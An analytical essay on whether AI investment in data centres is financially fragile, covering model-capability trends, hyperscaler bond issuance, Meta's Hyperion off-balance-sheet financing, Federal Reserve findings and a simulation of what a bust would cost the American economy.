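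Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the famous trend lines are badly misleading. Naam estimates that models complete in-house tasks 80% of the time when the tasks are about 12 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes long at Google. Extrapolations from METR's data for the same models give task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. OpenAI's in-house figure also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations imply.

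A gap this large is a good reason not to expect a model with a 27-hour horizon to replace three days of an employee's work, but it is weaker evidence of a plateau. Staff may give agents harder jobs as the agents improve, which would hold the success rate down, and some of the jobs may be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. The slow growth between June and October is more direct evidence of a plateau, but it covers only four months, and other companies would need to publish similar data to show whether it is typical.

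### Why fast progress may not reach investors

By nearly every broad technical measure, AI progress had not plateaued as of December 2026. This removes one reason to expect low revenue, but it doesn't show that data centres or AI developers will earn back their costs. METR's tests don't include prices, and only a quarter of American businesses use AI.

Models can improve without earning their developers more money, mainly because of cheap rivals. Epoch AI found that the best free models that run on a single consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less, so developers can't charge a premium for a new ability for long.

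However fast models improve, a developer can charge extra for a new capability only until a free model matches it. Suppose a developer's new model is the first that can do four-hour jobs, and a free model can do them a year later. The developer has one year to charge extra for them. At the end of that year, its own best model will handle 13-hour jobs if the length of job models can do doubles every 7 months, or 40-hour jobs if it doubles every 3.6 months. The faster pace gives the developer more to sell, but only to customers who have jobs that long and can tell whether the model did them properly. Customers who need only four-hour jobs can switch to the free model at either pace.

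## Where the debt sits and what a bust would cost

If AI revenue falls short, the damage outside the industry will depend on who paid for the data centres. Suppose a data centre that cost $100 million turns out to be worth $70 million. A company that paid for it out of profits has lost $30 million of its shareholders' money, and the loss may spread no further. If the company borrowed $90 million of the cost with only the data centre as collateral, its owners lose their $10 million and the lenders lose the other $20 million. The lenders may have borrowed too. If they can't repay their own banks, or have to sell other loans quickly, people who never invested in AI lose money as well.

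The building has lost $30 million of value in both cases. Heavy borrowing is therefore weak evidence for the investment claim, which could be true even of a boom that hurts only shareholders. The separate fragility claim is that a modest disappointment would set off much larger losses.

### From profits to borrowing

At the start of 2026 the industry was only beginning to rely on debt. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, found that the five hyperscalers had historically carried less debt than other American companies. The fastest change was in private credit, meaning loans that investment funds negotiate directly with borrowers. Private credit to AI-related companies had grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion, or nearly 8% of all private credit. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees judged the risks to the financial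 system "moderate", partly because AI loans made up only about 5% of the average fund's lending.

Aldasoro and colleagues also found that private-credit funds charged AI companies 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate and other borrowers 6.1, as if AI were an ordinary risk, while share prices implied extraordinary profits. The researchers concluded that either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were overestimating the profits.

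A third possibility is that both were right. A small chance of enormous profits can justify a high share price, but a lender gets back only the loan and the interest however well the borrower does. The loans also averaged $169 million, so the borrowers were mostly much smaller than the companies whose share prices people worry about.

Borrowing then grew very quickly. Van Nieuwerburgh projected in September that the five hyperscalers' capex would exceed their combined operating cash flow in 2026 for the first time. The figures below are in billions of dollars. Free cash flow is from the Chinese business outlet Yicai's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026), and bond figures, which include bonds in foreign currencies, are from Brill's *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (2026).

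| Company | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 | Bonds issued in 2026, to late November |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −33.5 | About 99 |
| Alphabet | −9.1 | About 80 |
| Meta | −2.1 | 25 |
| Microsoft | +18.6 | None listed |
| Oracle | No figure | 25 |

One quarter's cash flow can mislead. Alphabet's figure includes a $5.2 billion European Union fine, and Microsoft's looks better partly because suppliers delivered some computing capacity late. Meta's change is clearer. It spent $34.9 billion on capital spending, more than the $32.8 billion its operations brought in, whereas a year earlier it had $10.6 billion left over. Meta is in no immediate danger, according to *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026), because it still holds more than $82 billion in cash and securities.

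Amazon's free cash flow was minus $42 billion over the 12 months to September. It raised more than twice that shortfall from bonds in 2026, presumably because it was borrowing ahead for 2027, when it plans to spend still more. By late October it was the world's fourth-largest bond issuer of the year, after Germany, the European Union and Italy, according to *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录* (董静, 2026).

Estimates of the industry's total borrowing vary widely. 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元* (2026) gives $599 billion for 2026 up to 29 November, about 2.7 times the $226 billion for all of 2025. The Federal Reserve counted more than $680 billion by October. Bonds from the five hyperscalers alone come to between $228 billion and $296 billion, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). The larger totals cover more kinds of borrower and debt, but even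 the Federal Reserve's total leaves out some private placements.

### How Meta is paying for Hyperion

Bonds that a company issues itself appear in its accounts. Much of the other borrowing doesn't, and the best-documented example is Hyperion, a Meta campus of about two gigawatts that should open in 2029. Van Nieuwerburgh describes the arrangement, which works like this:

1. Meta owned the whole project at first. It sold 80% to the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion and kept 20%.
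2. Their joint venture, Beignet, borrowed $27 billion in October 2025 towards a project worth about $30 billion. Beignet is a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company set up to own an asset and borrow against it.
3. Meta agreed to rent the entire campus under five successive four-year leases, which run from 2029 until the debt matures in 2049. The rent pays the lenders.
4. Every four years, Meta can give up all or part of the campus. That part then goes up for sale, and if it fetches less than an agreed minimum, Meta pays the difference. This promise is a residual value guarantee.

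If the guaranteed minimum were $20 billion, for instance, and the best offer were $12 billion, Meta would owe $8 billion.

The $30 billion probably leaves out most of the chips. Based on Van Nieuwerburgh's estimates for a one-gigawatt campus, buildings and power connections for two gigawatts would cost about $26 billion, and chips and other equipment another $56 billion.

Very little of this appears on Meta's balance sheet. Beignet owes the $27 billion, and Meta doesn't have to include Beignet's debts in its accounts because it holds only a minority stake. Meta also leaves out the future leases and the guarantee. American accounting rules generally require a company to count a lease renewal only if it is reasonably certain, and a payment under a guarantee only if it is probable. If Meta thought there was a 60% chance that it would renew and a 40% chance that it would leave, neither might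 be likely enough to record, even though Meta would have to do one or the other.

Van Nieuwerburgh is right that Meta's reported debt understates what it has promised. He goes slightly too far in writing that one of the two liabilities is certain to materialise, because Meta would owe nothing under the guarantee if the campus sold for more than the minimum.

Borrowing this way costs Meta more. Beignet's debt yields 6.58%, at least a percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds, and Van Nieuwerburgh puts the extra interest at more than $5 billion over the life of the debt. He thinks Meta accepts the cost because investors value it like a fast-growing software company, and heavy debts on its balance sheet could threaten that valuation and its credit rating. Meta has also passed some of the risk to Blue Owl.

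### What a 10% fall in value would do

Debt magnifies the owners' losses. If debt paid for a share $d$ of an asset, and the asset's value then falls by a share $f$, the owners lose this fraction of their stake, up to all of it:

$$\text{owners' loss} = \frac{f}{1-d}$$

At Hyperion $d$ is 0.9, so a 10% fall costs the owners 0.1/0.1, or everything they put in. On Meta's own balance sheet at the end of 2025, $d$ was about 0.25, and the same fall would have cost the owners about 13%. This is how a falling value would divide between Hyperion's owners and lenders if there were no guarantee:

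| Fall in value | Campus worth | Owners lose, of $3 billion | Lenders lose, of $27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $28.5 billion | $1.5 billion | Nothing |
| 10% | $27 billion | $3 billion | Nothing |
| 20% | $24 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| 40% | $18 billion | $3 billion | $9 billion |

The guarantee greatly changes how the last column should be read, because lenders are relying on Meta's finances more than on the value of the campus. That is why the rating agency Standard & Poor's rated the debt only one notch below Meta's own. While Meta remains financially strong, the 90% figure makes the debt sound riskier than it is.

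However, the guarantee returns the loss to Meta, most likely when computing is in surplus. Other companies would then be giving up data centres too, which would lower the price each campus could fetch and increase what every guarantor owed. A lender with guarantees from five hyperscalers could have them all come due in the same year.

Hyperion is an extreme case, but Van Nieuwerburgh expects debt to cover 70 to 80% of the cost of many data-centre buildings and their power supply. He estimates that similar structures have issued about $1.4 trillion of debt, around half of it held by banks, according to 许 in *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%*.

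### What regulators cannot see

The Federal Reserve first looked closely at this borrowing in its *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026, where it examined Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). The seven companies had signed more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet started. They had also made more than $2 trillion of other commitments through residual value guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, under which a customer pays whether or not it uses what it ordered. Their ordinary debt should pass $800 billion by the end of the year.

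Adding these figures together and treating the sum as debt would be a mistake. A $20 billion guarantee may count as $20 billion even if the company ends up paying nothing. The Federal Reserve also did not discount payments due years from now, which makes the total look larger. The $3 trillion is closer to the most these companies could have to pay than to what they should expect to pay.

Finding out who would lose money is harder. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private-credit vehicles hold the riskier portions of developers' debt. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data-centre developers, special-purpose vehicles, private-credit funds and utilities. That total combines loans to Microsoft with loans for half-built data centres, so it gives little idea of likely losses.

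Not knowing which funds hold the losses can make a crisis worse. If investors know that some funds have lost $20 billion but not which ones, they may withdraw money from all of them, which would force healthy funds to sell assets at low prices. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned in November that this kind of opacity could deepen a sell-off.

Gomes (2026), in *The Fed doesn’t know who’s financing the $3 trillion AI boom*, argues that the central bank needs better data on how much lenders have borrowed, when debts fall due and who ultimately bears the losses. Gomes compares this gap to policymakers' failure to understand mortgage finance before 2008, but thinks predicting another financial crisis is unwarranted. Van Nieuwerburgh also considers it too early to call the risk systemic.

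The Federal Reserve asked 23 contacts at banks, funds and other financial firms which risks stood out, and 20 of them (87%) named AI, up from 50% in the spring. Many were also thinking of share prices and AI-assisted cyberattacks, so the result doesn't measure worry about debt alone.

### Why the largest borrowers may be safe

Brill, who manages corporate bonds at the investment firm Invesco, argues against alarm over hyperscalers' debt. It has risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024, but their earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation have risen by $323 billion. Brill expects the companies' combined free cash flow to reach a low of about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive by 2029.

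The comparison is even more favourable than it looks, because the debt is a one-time total and EBITDA comes in every year. Interest on $365 billion of debt at 5.5% is about $20 billion a year.

But EBITDA makes this industry's finances look better than they are because it leaves out depreciation. If a data centre brings in $10 billion a year after running costs but has to spend $8 billion a year replacing equipment, it has at most $2 billion a year left to repay its lenders. Brill's outlook also depends on a forecast that EBITDA will grow by 30% a year from 2026 to 2029, which assumes much of the revenue that is in dispute. Growth at that rate would more than double EBITDA, while growth of 15% a year would raise it by only about half. According to a disclosure in Brill's article, Invesco may also hold these companies' debt.

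Bond prices support Brill's view of the strongest companies. In late November, investors in American investment-grade (highly rated) bonds demanded yields less than 0.8 percentage points above those on government debt. Technology companies are only part of that market, though, and conditions were worse for weaker borrowers. 董静 reports that data-centre developers were paying up to 7.2% on investment-grade bonds and that insurance against a default by Meta or Oracle had become much more expensive. 樊志菁 (2026) reports in *美联储重磅报告* that some funds that lend to smaller companies were limiting withdrawals, but also relays the Federal Reserve's view that the banking system remains sound.

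Both sides may therefore be right about different borrowers. Amazon could probably absorb a large loss on its data centres, but a developer with one campus, one tenant and 80% debt financing could not. That developer's lenders are safe only as long as the tenant keeps paying.

### What a reversal would do to the American economy

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, estimated what the economy would lose by first estimating what the boom has added. He used FRB/US, a model with 284 equations that the Federal Reserve's staff use for forecasting and policy analysis, and compared the economy with and without the boom:

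| Part of the boom | Effect on GDP by the third quarter of 2026 | Effect on the unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre spending alone | +0.3% | −0.1 points |
| Data-centre spending and share-price gains | +0.6% | −0.3 points |

The first effect is small because most of the equipment comes from abroad. Spending on data centres and their equipment had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumed that 75% of the extra spending went on imports, which don't count towards American GDP. That leaves about 0.3% of GDP (1.3% × 0.25).

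Earlier estimates of the boom's contribution to growth were much larger. Aldasoro and colleagues, for example, wrote that investment in information technology had accounted for almost half of American growth in recent quarters. They used a broader measure than Furman did and warned that such figures may overstate the contribution because some of the equipment is imported.

Share prices matter because households spend more when their investments are worth more. Seven companies closely tied to the buildout account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT's release. The economy was already close to full employment, so in the model the Federal Reserve responds to the extra demand by raising interest rates. This reduces housebuilding and other investment, which limits the boom's effect on GDP.

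In the model, a bust has much the same effects in reverse. If the building boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. Furman describes this as "nothing resembling a recession". Foreign suppliers would bear much of the fall in spending, since the extra imports come to about 1% of American GDP, or roughly $340 billion a year.

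History suggests a somewhat larger cost. Aldasoro and colleagues studied six earlier investment booms in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan, and found that growth was on average more than a percentage point lower in the year after the boom than during it. The worst slowdown followed the dot-com boom, which was among the smaller ones relative to the economy. But six cases are very few, and other events may also have affected growth. The American oil boom of the 1970s, for instance, ended in 1981, when very high interest rates were causing a recession anyway.

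Furman calls his estimate the output of "just one model, not the definitive truth", and it leaves out several things that could raise or lower the cost of a bust. It doesn't include any productivity gains from AI, which could continue even if the companies that built the data centres lost money. It also assumes that only the gains in AI shares disappear, although a panic could bring down other shares too. Most important for judging fragility, the simulation reverses the spending and the share prices but includes no wave of defaults, and FRB/US has no detailed network of lenders through which one failure could cause another. The estimate is reasonable for a bust that mainly hurts shareholders, but it can't show that the debt is safe.

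### Financing data that would test for fragility

Total debt is a poor test because $600 billion owed by Amazon would carry very different risks from $600 billion owed by single-campus developers. A proper test needs a list of the special-purpose vehicles that shows what each one's assets are worth, how much it owes, when the debt falls due, who rents the campus, who guarantees the campus's value, and who holds the debt. Regulators could then calculate what would happen if data centres lost 20% of their value.

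For Hyperion, a 20% fall in value would wipe out the owners' equity and leave the assets worth $3 billion less than the debt. If Meta's guarantee covered that shortfall, the lenders would lose nothing. Regulators would have to repeat the calculation for every vehicle at once, add up what each guarantor would owe, and check whether the guarantor could pay. The results would strongly support the claim of fragility if a fall of that size left several banks or insurers short of capital, and would count against it if shareholders bore nearly all the losses.

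The Bank of England is running a related exercise on how private markets would cope with stress. It plans an update in early 2027 and a full report in the second quarter. Until someone publishes such results, outsiders have to rely on prices and behaviour. They can watch whether developers can refinance loans as they fall due, whether funds keep limiting withdrawals, and whether default insurance becomes more expensive for companies with strong cash flow as well as for weak ones. These are useful warnings, but they measure lenders' fears, which may be too high or too low. Actual defaults would be better evidence, but some of the most important commitments will not come due for years, such as Meta's first lease at Hyperion, which runs until 2033.
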